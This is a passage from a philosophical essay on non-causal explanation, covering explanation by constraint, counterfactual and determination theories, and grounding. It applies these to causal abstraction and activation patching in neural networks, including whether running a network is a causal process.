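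The philosopher Marc Lange has the most developed theory of such cases. In his definition, which Saatsi quotes, an *explanation by constraint* shows how a fact arises from others that have "some variety of necessity stronger than ordinary laws of nature possess". The law of gravity is necessary in the sense that nothing can break it, but a different law could have held in its place. Mathematical truths couldn't have been different, and Lange thinks that some physical principles lie in between. *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) adds that these explanations may mention causes, but they are non-causal because they explain through facts about the framework that any possible cause must fit.

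The main example in Lange's *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (2011) is Archimedes' principle, the principle that a fluid pushes a submerged body up with a force equal to the weight of the fluid the body displaces. The usual explanation cites pressure. For an upright cylinder of height h and end area A submerged in a fluid of density ρ, the pressure on the bottom exceeds the pressure on the top by ρgh, where g is the strength of gravity. The net upward force is therefore ρghA, which is the weight of the fluid the cylinder displaces.

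There is also a derivation from the conservation of energy. Raise a body of mass m_b slowly through a distance s, using a force F. The body gains energy m_b·g·s. Meanwhile fluid of the same volume, with mass m_f, moves down to fill the gap and loses m_f·g·s. The work done must equal the net gain:

F·s = m_b·g·s − m_f·g·s, so F = m_b·g − m_f·g

Lifting the body therefore takes less force than its weight, and the difference, m_f·g, is the upward push of the fluid. This argument does not describe how the fluid pushes.

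Lange asks whether the second derivation explains anything or is just a convenient way to calculate. The derivation requires only that gravity conserves energy. Perhaps the general law is just a list of facts about each force, such as that gravity conserves energy and that electricity does. Most of the list would then be irrelevant to floating bodies, and the relevant part would follow from the law of gravity, so the derivation would be a roundabout way of citing a force. In that case energy conservation would be what Lange calls a *coincidence*, meaning that the forces all conserve energy but for separate reasons, like two people who visit the same shopping mall on different errands.

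If energy conservation is a *constraint*, on the other hand, the forces conserve energy because any force would have to. Lange tests for this by asking whether energy would still have been conserved if there had been additional kinds of force. It would have been if conservation is a constraint, but if conservation is a coincidence, the answer depends on the new forces.

The difference affects what we can explain. The pressure explanation assumes that a fluid left to itself stays still. Newton's laws of motion permit a further force that would make this false by setting still fluid circulating from top to bottom and back. Checking the actual forces one by one would show that none of them does this, but wouldn't reveal a common reason. Energy conservation provides one if it is a constraint, because circulating fluid would gain energy of motion without losing any elsewhere. Lange concludes that,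 in that case, a list of the actual forces doesn't explain why there is no circulating force, because it makes a necessity look like a coincidence.

Lange doesn't claim that energy conservation is a constraint. *There sweep great general principles* (Lange 2012) leaves that question to science. *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws* (Andersen 2018) replies that the question isn't simply empirical. Andersen has a point, because the hypothesis that energy conservation is a constraint and the hypothesis that it isn't agree about every force that exists, so it is difficult to think of an experiment that would decide between them. Physicists can show that a conservation law follows from a symmetry they would expect any new force to respect, which is some reason to treat the law as a constraint. They can't yet say whether other conservation laws are constraints. For instance, the conservation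 of baryon number implies that the proton never decays, but Lange thinks nobody knows whether it also explains this. *Explanations by Constraint Not Just in Physics* (Lange 2023) argues that linguists have implicitly relied on constraints too, so they may not be peculiar to physics.

### Necessity or dependence?

Saatsi agrees with Lange that many of these explanations are non-causal, but doubts that necessity makes them explanatory. He discusses Lange's example of a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. We could prove this for the number 23 alone by pure logic, without any general arithmetic. Someone who followed the proof would know that the mother was bound to fail, but would hardly understand why. Arithmetic adds that she would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, or with one child. Saatsi thinks that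 causal and non-causal explanations both explain by giving such information about what would have been different. The example of the two kilograms is a further problem for Lange, since the answer "1 + 1 = 2" explains almost nothing even though it is as necessary as anything could be.

Reutlinger, in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, turns this idea into a definition. An explanation consists of general statements together with particular facts, and it must meet three conditions:

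- The statements are true, or approximately true.
- Together they imply the explanandum, or a probability for it.
- The general statements imply that if the particular facts had been different in at least one possible way, the explanandum (or its probability) would have been different.

Reutlinger applies this to the bridges of Königsberg. Euler's theorem is the general statement, and the numbers of bridges are the particular facts. If those numbers had been suitable, the walk would have been possible. The theorem stays fixed, so we don't have to imagine different mathematics. The explanation of the orbits also fits this account. Gauss's law and the laws of motion are the general statements, and the number of spatial dimensions, d, is the particular fact. The factor (4 − d) shows exactly how the stability of the orbits depends on d.

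The theory does less well with the claim that no force makes fluids circulate because energy is conserved. If energy had not been conserved, there *might* have been such a force, but there might equally have been none. Reutlinger's third condition requires that the explanandum *would* have been different. Saatsi acknowledges that the required information doesn't seem to be available for some of Lange's examples. Reutlinger has a related difficulty with explanations that cite only necessary truths. If the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 explains why the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is true, we must ask what would have happened if 1 + 1 had not been 2. He leaves open whether to make sense of such questions, to deny that these are explanations, or to accept that the theory doesn't cover everything.

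Lange and Saatsi also disagree about a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Lange says it has at least four resting positions whatever the details of the forces, because its two angles together form a space shaped like the surface of a doughnut. Saatsi objects that the forces matter, because suitably arranged forces give the pendulum at least eight resting positions, or at least twelve. This shows that the forces help explain how many resting positions a particular pendulum has, but it doesn't undermine Lange's explanation of why every double pendulum has at least four.

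The minimum seems to hold because so much else is irrelevant to it. In *Explanatory Abstractions*, Jansson and Saatsi (2016) examine the suggestion that some abstract explanations work by showing what an outcome does not depend on, and defend an account based on dependence. Woodward (2018) is more accommodating, and in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* he considers three ways to relax his own theory. One keeps the what-if questions but no longer requires the answers to describe interventions, so the orbits example counts as an explanation. Another allows generalisations that hold for mathematical reasons, so the bridges example counts. The third drops the what-if requirement, so information about irrelevance can count too. *General Interventionist Theory* (Victor Gijsbers) instead extends the interventionist theory itself to non-causal explanations.

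### The causal reply

Other philosophers think that explanations like these are still causal. David Lewis held in 1986 that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which can be done without naming a cause. In *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, Skow defends a version of this view. If a stone breaks a window and we learn that Huey didn't throw it, we know a little more about why the window broke, even if we can't say whether Dewey or Louie threw the stone.

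Lewis's best-known example is a star that stops collapsing because physics supposedly allows no state more collapsed than the one it has reached. He thought that nothing caused the collapse to stop, and that saying so still gives information about the event's causal history. Skow shows that the physics is wrong, because the pressure of the star's electrons stops the collapse and more collapsed states are always available. But he accepts Lewis's point about uncaused events, and adds that information about what it would have taken for something else to happen instead is also causal.

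On this view, citing a law can be a way of giving causal information. For example, a certain meteor is travelling slower than light because no material thing can reach the speed of light. Skow argues that this explanation gives information about all the meteor's causes, since it implies that no physically possible change to them would have made the meteor go that fast. Mathematical theorems can also give causal information in this way. At this moment, two points on opposite sides of the earth have the same temperature and the same air pressure, because a theorem guarantees such a pair whenever both quantities vary continuously. Skow counts this as causal information because the theorem implies that nothing could have prevented it.

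Kment (2015) says in *Modality, Metaphysics, and Method* that a law can help to explain an event without causing it. When a cup falls off a table and breaks, on his view, it breaks partly because someone pushed it and partly because there is a law of gravity. Skow can agree that the law isn't a cause, since his view requires only that whoever cites the law tells us something about the causes.

Michael Strevens interprets the Königsberg case causally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In his view, the mathematics merely represents how the bridges limit where a walker can go. This is quite persuasive for bridges, which physically direct people's movements. The encyclopedia notes that it is less persuasive for the strawberries, because no structure seems to limit what the mother can do.

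The causal reply partly works for the orbits. One event to explain is the earth's staying close to its orbit for the past million years. In five dimensions, something would have had to push the earth back after every small disturbance, but in three dimensions gravity is enough. We can therefore learn something from the number of dimensions about what the earth's causal history had to include, even though that number isn't itself a cause.

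But the derivation explained why stable orbits are *possible*. This possibility isn't an event and has no causal history, and it would exist even in a universe without planets. Skow limits his thesis to particular events and explicitly sets aside explanations of laws. He does suggest extending it to general facts, which one could explain by saying what it would have taken for a different type of event to occur. One could then say that orbits would have been unstable if space had a fourth dimension, and call this causal information. Reutlinger would accept the same statement but call the dependence non-causal, so the disagreement would be only over the label.

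Skow considers the objection that what makes an explanation causal in his broad sense may not be what makes it explanatory. He replies that he can't separate the two in the case of an imagined law that stops bodies at a boundary. We can separate them in the case of the orbits, because we derived the factor (4 − d) without any facts about a planet's history. The factor has consequences for the earth's past only if we add that the earth exists.

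## Determination in metaphysics, from grounding to a general theory of explanation

Metaphysicians discuss explanations that have even less to do with causal histories than the explanation of stable orbits. Most philosophers who accept sets think that {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates, existed because Socrates did, and not the other way round. His parents caused him to exist, but nobody had to do anything further to produce the set. Similarly, if Ann is in Paris, the sentence "Ann is in Paris or Bob is in Rome" is true because its first half is true, even though no process connects the truth of the first half to the truth of the whole sentence.

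Philosophers usually call the relation in these examples *grounding*, where a fact holds in virtue of more basic facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* adds the example that Socrates's cloak has a colour because it is green. Most philosophers think that grounds are sufficient for what they ground but needn't be necessary, since a red cloak would have had a colour too. Grounding also requires more than necessity, because Socrates and the set {Socrates} can't exist without each other, yet only the set's existence is explained by the other's.

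A grounding explanation can mention causes. Some philosophers think that to be in pain is to be in a state that plays a certain role, such as making a person wince and avoid whatever hurt them. On this view, Socrates is in pain because the firing of certain nerve fibres plays that role in him. The role is partly causal, but the firing fills the role rather than causing it to be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this kind of explanation is non-causal because of how the two facts are related, whatever the facts are about.

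### Telling grounding from causation

Wilson (2020), in *Classifying Dependencies*, looks for a test that sorts any case of dependence into causation or grounding, and rejects six of the obvious candidates. The most popular is probably timing, since causes usually come before their effects, while grounds usually occur at the same time as what they ground. But in Newtonian mechanics a force arguably causes an acceleration at the same moment, and the fact that a building is a church may be partly grounded in its consecration centuries ago.

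Interventions don't distinguish grounding from causation either. A house's being emerald green grounds its being green, and painting a red house emerald green makes it green, so intervening on a ground can change what it grounds. Woodward excludes such cases with a condition called *independent fixability*, which requires that each variable in a causal model can be set to any of its values while the others are set to any of theirs. A house can't be emerald green without being green, so the two variables can't both appear in one causal model. Wilson replies that the distinction then depends on which combinations of values are possible, and no longer on manipulation.

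That suggests another test, which is whether the connection holds necessarily, as grounding connections would and causal ones wouldn't. Wilson thinks this test fails because some grounding depends on rules that people could change. A person is a citizen of the European Union because they are a citizen of a member state. If the EU instead granted citizenship by birthplace, the same person might keep both citizenships, but their national citizenship would no longer ground their EU citizenship.

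Wilson's own test classifies a dependence by its *mediating principle*, the general truth that explains why one particular fact depends on another. The breaking of a window depends causally on the throwing of a stone because laws of nature connect the two, while {Socrates} depends non-causally on Socrates because the principles of set theory connect them.

The test gives a clear verdict on the bridges of Königsberg. Euler's theorem isn't a law of nature, so the dependence isn't causal. The orbits come out the other way, because the link there is physical, even if nobody could ever intervene on the number of dimensions. Anyone who wants to call both examples non-causal therefore needs a different test. (A principle that is only doubtfully a law of nature gives a doubtful verdict, which Wilson accepts.)

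### Modelling grounding with equations

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer proposes to treat grounding with the same tools as causation. Grounding fits easily into the equations of a causal model. Let P and Q be two statements, with the value 1 if true and 0 if false. Let D be "P or Q" and C be "P and Q". Then:

- D = max(P, Q)
- C = min(P, Q)

Suppose P is 1 and Q is 0, so that D is 1 and C is 0. If we change P to 0, D becomes 0. If we change Q to 1 instead, D stays at 1 and C becomes 1. The equations therefore show that both complex statements depend on P and Q, but in different ways. The equations also have a direction, because we compute D's value from P's and not the reverse. Necessity alone couldn't supply a direction in the case of Socrates and his set.

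*Grounding is not Causation* presents such comparisons as a response to critics who find grounding too mysterious to explain anything. It quotes Schaffer's remark that grounding is "something like metaphysical causation". Schaffer thinks the two relations are closely analogous. Wilson believes that grounding is a type of causation, though he sets that view aside when he looks for the difference between them.

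Koslicki (2016), in *Where Grounding and Causation Part Ways*, warns that the analogy between grounding and causation is weaker if the formalism applies to them in significantly different ways. It seems to. A network component that returns the larger of its two inputs has the same equation as the statement "P or Q", D = max(P, Q). A researcher can overwrite the component's output with 0 while leaving an input at 1, but the same operation on the statements would require "P or Q" to be false while P is true, which is impossible. Schaffer thinks the relations also differ in that causation can involve chance and grounding can't. So equations can represent both kinds of dependence, but an equation alone doesn't show which kind it represents.

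### Gijsbers's determination theory

One could also start with explanation in general and distinguish causes from grounds later. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, holds that to explain a fact is to show what determined it. Physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its particles because they think that motion determines what the gas does. They also admire theories that leave few alternatives, such as one whose symmetries would permit only the forces that exist. If Mr Jones went to bed at nine on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, that is a reason to predict that he will do the same on Thursday, but it doesn't explain why he did. If we add that he never breaks a habit unless something unexpected happens, and that nothing did, we have an explanation, because we now know what determined his bedtime.

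Gijsbers thinks that any kind of determination can be written as a valid argument with true premises, such as "The vase fell, falling makes such vases break, so it broke." Most valid arguments explain nothing, however, so he uses two ideas to pick out those that do. The first is that explanations are contrastive, which means they tell us that one thing is the case rather than an alternative because something else is the case rather than its own alternative. The second is that changing the explaining fact must make a difference to the fact explained.

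A request for explanation therefore has the form "Why E rather than any other member of the set D_E?", where the members of D_E are propositions that exclude one another. An explanation is a set of propositions that meets five conditions:

1. It includes at least one claim of the form "F is true, rather than any other member of D_F", where D_F is another set of mutually exclusive propositions with at least two members.
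2. It includes the claim that some member of D_E is true.
3. It deductively implies E.
4. It deductively implies that, for every false proposition in every such D_F, some intervention would make that proposition true and would leave E with a probability of less than one.
5. Everything in it is true.

Gijsbers claims that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. Condition 4 excludes irrelevant facts. Suppose someone hexes a lump of salt, drops it in water and says it dissolved because it was hexed. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the hex does imply the result. But unhexed salt dissolves too, so removing the hex would make no difference.

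Condition 4 also applies to *every* alternative we list. Suppose Adam eats an apple because it is green and he likes green fruit. He likes yellow fruit too, but detests orange fruit. We can say that he ate the apple because it was green rather than orange, but it would be odd to say that he ate it because it was green rather than yellow or orange, since he would have eaten a yellow one. The explanation must also contain enough information to show that the condition holds for each alternative. If we know only that Adam eats all green fruit and that there is some fruit of other colours he doesn't eat, we can't explain his eating the apple by its being green rather than red, because he may eat red fruit too.

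Condition 2 lets the question narrow the possibilities. Suppose that when Adam is hungry he either eats the apple or saves it for later, and when he isn't hungry he feeds it to the snake. His hunger doesn't explain why he ate the apple rather than saving it. But it does explain why he ate it rather than feeding it to the snake, because that question excludes saving it, and of the two remaining options, he eats the apple only when he is hungry and feeds it to the snake only when he isn't.

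Woodward's four conditions on an intervention refer to causation, so a theory that isn't limited to causes can't use them unchanged. Gijsbers generalises the notion by treating a set of mutually exclusive propositions as a variable. The variable's value is whichever proposition is true, and an intervention changes which one is true. An intervention is a completely specific change to the actual situation, so in a deterministic world E either still follows or doesn't. If intervening on one variable makes a difference to another, the first determines the second, whether or not we would call the relation causal. People seldom mention interventions when they explain something, but Gijsbers thinks that words like "cause" usually imply them, and that for mathematical explanations we have to reconstruct them ourselves.

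The explanation of the Königsberg case meets all five conditions, although a theorem connects the bridges to the impossibility of the walk. The question is why the walk was impossible rather than possible. The explanation is that four land masses, rather than two or none, had an odd number of bridges, together with Euler's theorem and the fact that the bridges connected the whole town. This implies that the walk was impossible, and that it would have become possible if one new bridge had reduced the four to two, or two new bridges had reduced them to none.

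The theory therefore stands between the two camps. It keeps Woodward's idea that an explanation shows what would happen under interventions, but it does not require the dependence to be causal. Wilson's painted house suggests that this position is stable, because it shows that interventions can reveal dependence that isn't causal. Like Lange, Gijsbers thinks that an explanation shows why something had to be so, but he means that it had to be so given certain other facts, which may themselves be accidental. This avoids Lange's trouble with the two one-kilogram objects. For Gijsbers, the mass of each object, which could have been different, explains their combined mass, and "1 + 1 = 2" is only a premise that connects the individual masses to the total.

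Reutlinger's theory is similar, but it requires only that the explanandum would have been different under some alternative, whether or not an intervention could bring that alternative about. The number of spatial dimensions is therefore a harder case for Gijsbers than for Reutlinger. Gijsbers's condition 4 requires an intervention that changes the number. If Woodward is right that we have no sensible notion of such an intervention, the explanation of stable orbits fails the condition. If Gijsbers's generalised notion of intervention is loose enough to allow it, the theory covers the orbits, but then an intervention is not much more than a supposition that things had been otherwise.

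### Does every explanation rest on determination?

In *Against explanatory realism*, Taylor (2017) argues against the view that all explanations give information about what determined the fact they explain. In the strong version, an explanation must identify something responsible for the fact. In the weak version, any information about what determined the fact is enough, including the sort of negative information that Skow counts as causal. Taylor looks for counterexamples in how scientists, doctors and others actually explain things.

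Some explanations use analogies. We might tell someone that a furnace "wants" to keep the house at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and that the thermostat sets its desires. The furnace has no desires, so desires can't determine the temperature. One could reply that the analogy conveys causal information, but Taylor objects that the mechanism in a furnace is nothing like the one in a person. This objection seems too quick, because the listener still learns that the temperature depends on the thermostat setting and would have been lower if the setting had been lower, which is true however the furnace works.

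Others cite statistical rules. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are the counties with the highest rates, because small samples give extreme results more often than large ones. Suppose a disease strikes one person in a thousand at random. A county of 100 people will usually have no cases, but a single case would give it ten times the average rate. A county of a million will have close to 1,000 cases. Taylor points out that this explanation doesn't identify what gave anyone cancer. But the pattern among counties depends on their population sizes, and it would probably not have appeared if the counties had all been large. Population size therefore determines how likely the pattern was, even if it doesn't determine that the pattern occurred.

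Some explanations cite the rules of a game, as when a player was sent off because the rules of football require it after a deliberately harmful tackle. For Taylor, determination has to be productive, and a rule produces nothing. Wilson treats such rules as principles that connect grounds with what they ground, so that the ball's position helps to ground the fact that a goal has been scored. In the same way, the tackle could ground the fact that the player *ought* to leave the pitch. Whether the player actually leaves depends on the referee, whom the explanation takes for granted.

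One of Taylor's examples is absolute zero. At constant pressure, an ideal gas shrinks steadily as it cools, and would reach zero volume at −273.15 °C. Any lower temperature would require a negative volume, so there has to be a lowest temperature. But Taylor observes that the facts about gases follow from the existence of absolute zero and don't ground it. A critic could therefore say that the argument gives us a reason to believe there is a lowest temperature but doesn't explain why there is one. Taylor answers that showing a thing couldn't have been otherwise does explain why it is so. Saatsi's strawberry example counts against this, because someone can follow a proof that an outcome was inevitable and still have little idea why.

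Roski (2021), in *In defence of explanatory realism*, replies to Taylor that each counterexample either gives information about things that stand in productive determination relations or isn't a genuine explanation. The first option works well for the furnace, and the second for absolute zero. But this reply could be used to dismiss any counterexample unless we can tell which explanations are genuine without first asking whether they cite determination.

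Chance raises a different problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 20 times and gets no heads, which happens about once in a million attempts, then tosses it another 20 times and gets some. If the tosses are truly random, everything we can say to explain one result applies equally to the other. Taylor treats this as a difficulty for the view, not a counterexample, because causes may work by chance. Gijsbers has to say that neither result has an explanation, since nothing determined it. This is a serious drawback in parts of physics, but a minor one for a trained network that computes the same output every time it gets the same input.

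Taylor favours pluralism, the view that some explanations succeed by giving information about determination and others succeed without it. A pluralist can accept Euler's explanation of the bridges and that some explanations of networks work similarly. Only Gijsbers's claim to describe *all* explanations is at risk.

### Do explanations need grounding?

Kovacs, in *Grounding and the Argument from Explanatoriness*, accepts that the existence of Socrates explains the existence of {Socrates}, but denies that we need a special relation of grounding to account for this. The main argument for such a relation is that the familiar ones don't guarantee an explanation. For instance, the existence of {Socrates} necessitates the existence of Socrates without explaining it. Its proponents conclude that there must be another relation, in which one fact produces another, and which always comes with an explanation.

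Kovacs responds by combining familiar relations. Socrates's existence necessitates the existence of {Socrates}, and {Socrates} is a set built from Socrates, whereas Socrates isn't a set built from {Socrates}. Kovacs can therefore get the right direction of explanation without invoking grounding. He also questions the demand for a relation that guarantees explanation, since even causation doesn't meet it. The gravity of Mars slightly influenced how Rasputin died, but it doesn't explain his death. In a few cases, such as when a true half explains why an "or" sentence is true, there may be no underlying relation at all.

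A defender of grounding can reply that a single relation would unify these explanations, because one principle would cover sets, sentences and minds: if one fact grounds another, the first explains the second. Kovacs needs a separate principle for each. He answers that the defender must still accept all the familiar relations, and also adds a large number of grounding facts that nothing else explains, so the unity gained from a single principle comes with a loss of unity elsewhere. This seems right, and it leaves the dispute roughly even.

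Others use "grounds" to mean just "explains in a special, metaphysical way", not to name something that lies behind the explanation. They argue that we need the word to express this kind of explanation. Kovacs replies that we can say "explains" and add which familiar relation is involved, such as set membership or the relation of a part to a whole.

Gijsbers's theory can also do without a special relation. It uses interventions to test for determination, and this may even give the right direction for Socrates and his set. Preventing Socrates from existing would also prevent the set from existing. To test whether the set determines Socrates, we would have to remove the set and see whether Socrates disappeared as a result, but the only way to remove the set is to remove Socrates. Removing Socrates doesn't count as an intervention on the set if the generalised notion of intervention keeps Woodward's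 condition that an intervention affects the outcome only through the variable we intervene on.

### From hidden units to a high-level variable

This is relevant to causal abstraction. In the example of the network that compares two pairs of objects, the simple model has a variable B1, which is 1 when two hidden units, p1 and p2, have equal values. Although causal abstraction is a causal method, the relation between the two units and B1 isn't causal.

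When a researcher patches in 0 for p1 and 1 for p2, B1 is immediately 0. The network doesn't have to compute anything further, and no law of nature connects the units' values to B1's. The units fix B1 much as emerald paint fixes the fact that a house is green. Nor can the researcher keep p1 and p2 equal and set B1 to 0. By Woodward's condition of independent fixability, the three variables therefore don't belong in one causal model, which is a good reason for causal abstraction to use two models with a translation between them.

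The relation passes Gijsbers's test. In the base run, B1 was 1 rather than 0 because p1 and p2 were both 0, rather than 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. A patch that produced either alternative would have changed B1. Like the yellow apple, "both 1" has to be left off the list of alternatives, because writing 1 into both units would leave B1 at 1.

Wilson describes a similar arrangement in an iron girder. Neighbouring atoms affect one another according to the laws of electromagnetism, and the resulting pattern grounds the magnetisation of the whole girder. He distinguishes the laws that govern the atoms from the *level-connection principles* that link the pattern to the girder's magnetisation. The translation in causal abstraction is a level-connection principle. So when researchers explain a network's answer by the value of B1, their explanation is causal but also contains a claim about determination.

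A defender of the causal view may reply that the translation only changes the description. A temperature of 0 °C doesn't determine a temperature of 32 °F, because they are the same temperature and nothing determines itself. Similarly, perhaps "B1 is 1" is just a shorter way to write "p1 equals p2".

Part of the translation can be a change of description. In the networks that learned the task from examples, the experimenters had to rotate the activations before the simple model fitted, and a rotation loses no information. The step to B1 does lose information, because B1 is 0 both when the units are 0 and 1 and when they are 1 and 0. Nobody can recover the units' values from B1, so "B1 is 0" can't be another way to state them.

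It could still be another way to say that the units are *unequal*. But then they are unequal because one is 0 and the other is 1. In an ordinary run of this network, "unequal" amounts to "0 and 1, or 1 and 0", which is true because one of its halves is true. This is the standard example of grounding that we began with. So the objection moves the determination claim from the translation to the network without removing it.

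The defender's best option is probably to admit that the units fix B1 but deny that this explains much. That is fair in the case of B1. Few people would learn much from hearing that B1 is 1 because two units are both 0, and the interesting discovery is how B1 affects the network's answer. Experiments also decide which translation is right. If we had tied B1 to the other two units, p3 and p4, it would have been 0 in the base run, even though the first pair matched.

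The contrast between fixing and causing also depends on the steps *inside* the network being causal. But the step from p1 to the next layer is arithmetic too. If arithmetic alone connects them, by Wilson's test p1 doesn't cause anything in the next layer either.

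## Is running a network a causal process or the evaluation of a function?

When x is 3, the output of the two-unit network is 1·ReLU(1·3) + 1·ReLU(−1·3), which is 3. Given that input and those weights, the output couldn't have been anything else, just as 2 + 3 couldn't have been anything but 5. Nobody thinks that 2 and 3 cause 5, or that they come before it in time. If a network is simply a mathematical function, then its input and weights don't cause its output either, and every explanation of a network is an explanation by determination.

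A defender of the function view can describe patching as evaluating a second function, even though patching may seem to refute that view because the researcher changes h1 and the output changes. The original function is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and setting h1 to zero gives another function, g(x) = 0 + ReLU(−x). It was already true before the experiment that f(3) = 3 and g(3) = 0. The researcher has evaluated g as well as f, and f is unchanged. The formal theory of interventions fits this description. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention as an operation that turns one causal model into another, and they describe the result as "simply another model", which we run like the first.

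The fact that patching gives researchers control over the output doesn't settle the question either. In *Manipulation is key*, Elber-Dorozko (2018) argues that non-mechanistic explanations in the cognitive sciences also describe relations of manipulation and control.

But the function view has a weakness, because a function is strictly only a pairing of inputs with outputs. The two-unit network and a program that squares x and takes the positive square root are therefore the same function, and that function doesn't contain h1. Geiger and colleagues don't count recursive functions, a standard mathematical way of defining what can be computed, as computational models, because they think recursive functions capture only which outputs go with which inputs.

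The defender can reply that a network is a formula, and formulas have parts. ReLU(x) is part of one formula for the absolute value, and x² is part of another. This keeps the view purely mathematical, but the defender has to say why one formula is the right one when others give the same outputs. The obvious answer is that the computer follows that formula, which is a fact about a machine.

It is also unclear what it means for one number to determine another. Kuorikoski, in *Stockholm Philosophy Colloquium*, argues that if abstract objects exist, dependence between them is even more obscure than their existence, and if they don't, it is hard to see how the dependence could be a feature of the world. Kuorikoski suggests that a purely mathematical explanation instead improves our understanding of our own systems of reasoning and representation. If so, such an explanation of a language model would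 not provide the understanding of the model that someone was looking for.

### The machine that does the arithmetic

A run takes time and uses electricity. It happens on a chip, where patterns of charge stand for numbers, and the charges that stand for h1 help produce the charges that stand for y. Wilson's test classifies a dependence as causal or not by the kind of principle that connects the two facts. The dependence of y on h1 isn't causal in the formula, where arithmetic connects them, but the dependence between charges on the chip is causal because the laws of physics connect one pattern to the next. A patch is also a physical event, in which the researcher's program writes a 0 where the machine would otherwise have kept a 3.

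The difference between the formula and the machine matters most when the machine makes an error. Suppose the machine stores h1 in binary as 11, which is 3, and a stray particle flips the first digit. The machine now holds 01, which is 1, and it prints 1. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, calls this *miscomputation*, which occurs when a machine that is computing f on some input gives an output other than the one f assigns to that input. The function can't miscompute, because f(3) is 3 whatever happens to the chip. So no fact about f alone explains why the machine printed 1, and we have to mention the particle. The same circuits produce the correct output when nothing interferes, so that output has physical causes too.

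Geiger and colleagues go further and insist that anyone who uses a computational model in an explanation is committed, at least implicitly, to reading it causally. They say Alan Turing's analysis of computation was compelling partly because it gave a mechanical picture of a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They treat each cell of the tape at each moment as a variable, so an intervention holds a cell at some symbol and stops the device from rewriting it. They also point out that programmers regularly debug by reasoning about which variables affect which others.

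These examples show that a causal reading is natural, because programmers debug programs that run on machines and it's easy to imagine building Turing's device. They don't show that a causal reading is required. Working out f(3) with a pencil is also a physical process, but that f(3) = 3 doesn't depend on the pencil.

We can use a causal account like Chalmers's to tell which formula a physical process is running. Such an account requires the physical states to cause one another in the way the formula's steps lead to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* applies this kind of account to a rock warming in the morning sun. If we label four successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to act like a device that keeps reversing its own output. But the sun warms the rock, and one temperature doesn't cause the next, so on this account the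 rock isn't running that computation. A chip that runs the two-unit network does meet the causal requirement.

### Philosophers who deny that computational explanation is causal

Geiger and colleagues assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they name Piccinini, and Rusanen and Lappi, as philosophers who reject this assumption. Piccinini disagrees with them less than this suggests, at least in *Computing Mechanisms*, where he treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation that cites parts located in space and time. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, his 2015 book also treats computational explanation as a special case of mechanistic explanation.

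Piccinini contrasts mechanistic explanation with plain causal explanation because only the mechanistic kind distinguishes a system's successes from its failures. If a stray particle makes a computer print 1 instead of 3, the particle causes that output just as the circuits cause the 3 in a normal run. To say that the 1 was a mistake, we also have to know what the machine is for. So Piccinini adds a requirement to causal explanation without denying that the parts of a computer affect one another.

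Rusanen and Lappi, in *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, disagree more deeply. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. One of Marr's tasks for vision is to construct a three-dimensional description of a scene from two flat images. Rusanen and Lappi think that explanations at the computational level show how such a task depends on certain requirements for processing information, and that this dependence is formal, not causal. For example, a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same flat image, so a system given only one image needs further information to tell them apart, whether the image comes from an eye or a camera.

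They nevertheless accept that explanations of how the processing actually happens, in a brain for instance, are causal. They would presumably say the same about why the machine printed 3, so their disagreement with Geiger and colleagues concerns other questions. *Limitative computational explanations* makes a similar division, arguing that explanations of why certain problems can't be solved by computation are neither mechanistic nor interventionist, while other computational explanations are causal. Turing and Alonzo Church proved, for example, that no algorithm can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it is a theorem. The condition of any particular computer is irrelevant to explaining why no computer does this.

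### An abstract object with physical parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi appear to hold both views. They call neural networks "inherently abstract rather than physical systems". But they also require explanations of networks to consist of "real, physical entities" connected in an unbroken causal chain, which an abstract object can't be part of.

The two claims can be reconciled if "the network" sometimes means the formula and sometimes means a machine running it. Piccinini says that abstract computing mechanisms relate to concrete computers roughly as the triangles of geometry relate to triangular objects. We can prove things about the geometrical triangle and then apply them to a piece of wood that is close enough to triangular. Similarly, we can use the formula to work out what any machine will do if it runs the network correctly, and the causal explanation is about those runs.

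Ayonrinde and Jaburi's use of Marr's levels supports this reading. They put hardware at the implementation level and their own standard for a faithful explanation at the algorithmic level. That standard requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. A causal explanation at the algorithmic level leaves out the chip's design, so it can apply to the same network on different chips. But on this reading, "physical" has to mean something like "carried by some physical state in the run". Whether an activation is real then depends on how the software carries out the calculation, which the formula alone doesn't determine.

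### Two ways to multiply

Let A and B be tables of weights, or matrices, with no ReLU between them. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and B turns them into their sum and their difference:

- m₁ = x₁ + x₂
- m₂ = x₁ − x₂

A then adds these, so y = m₁ + m₂. A computer that works in this order computes A(Bx). But we can also multiply A and B first and apply the result to x, which computes (AB)x. The combined weights are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so y = 2x₁ + 0·x₂. The two programs give the same output for every input, apart from small rounding errors.

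If x is (3, 1), the first program computes m₁ = 4 and m₂ = 2, and then y = 6. The second computes 2·3 + 0·1 = 6 without ever producing a 4. On a second input, (3, 5), the first program's m₁ is 8. If we patch that value into its run on (3, 1), the output becomes 8 + 2 = 10. This shows that in the first program x₂ raises the output through m₁ and lowers it by the same amount through m₂.

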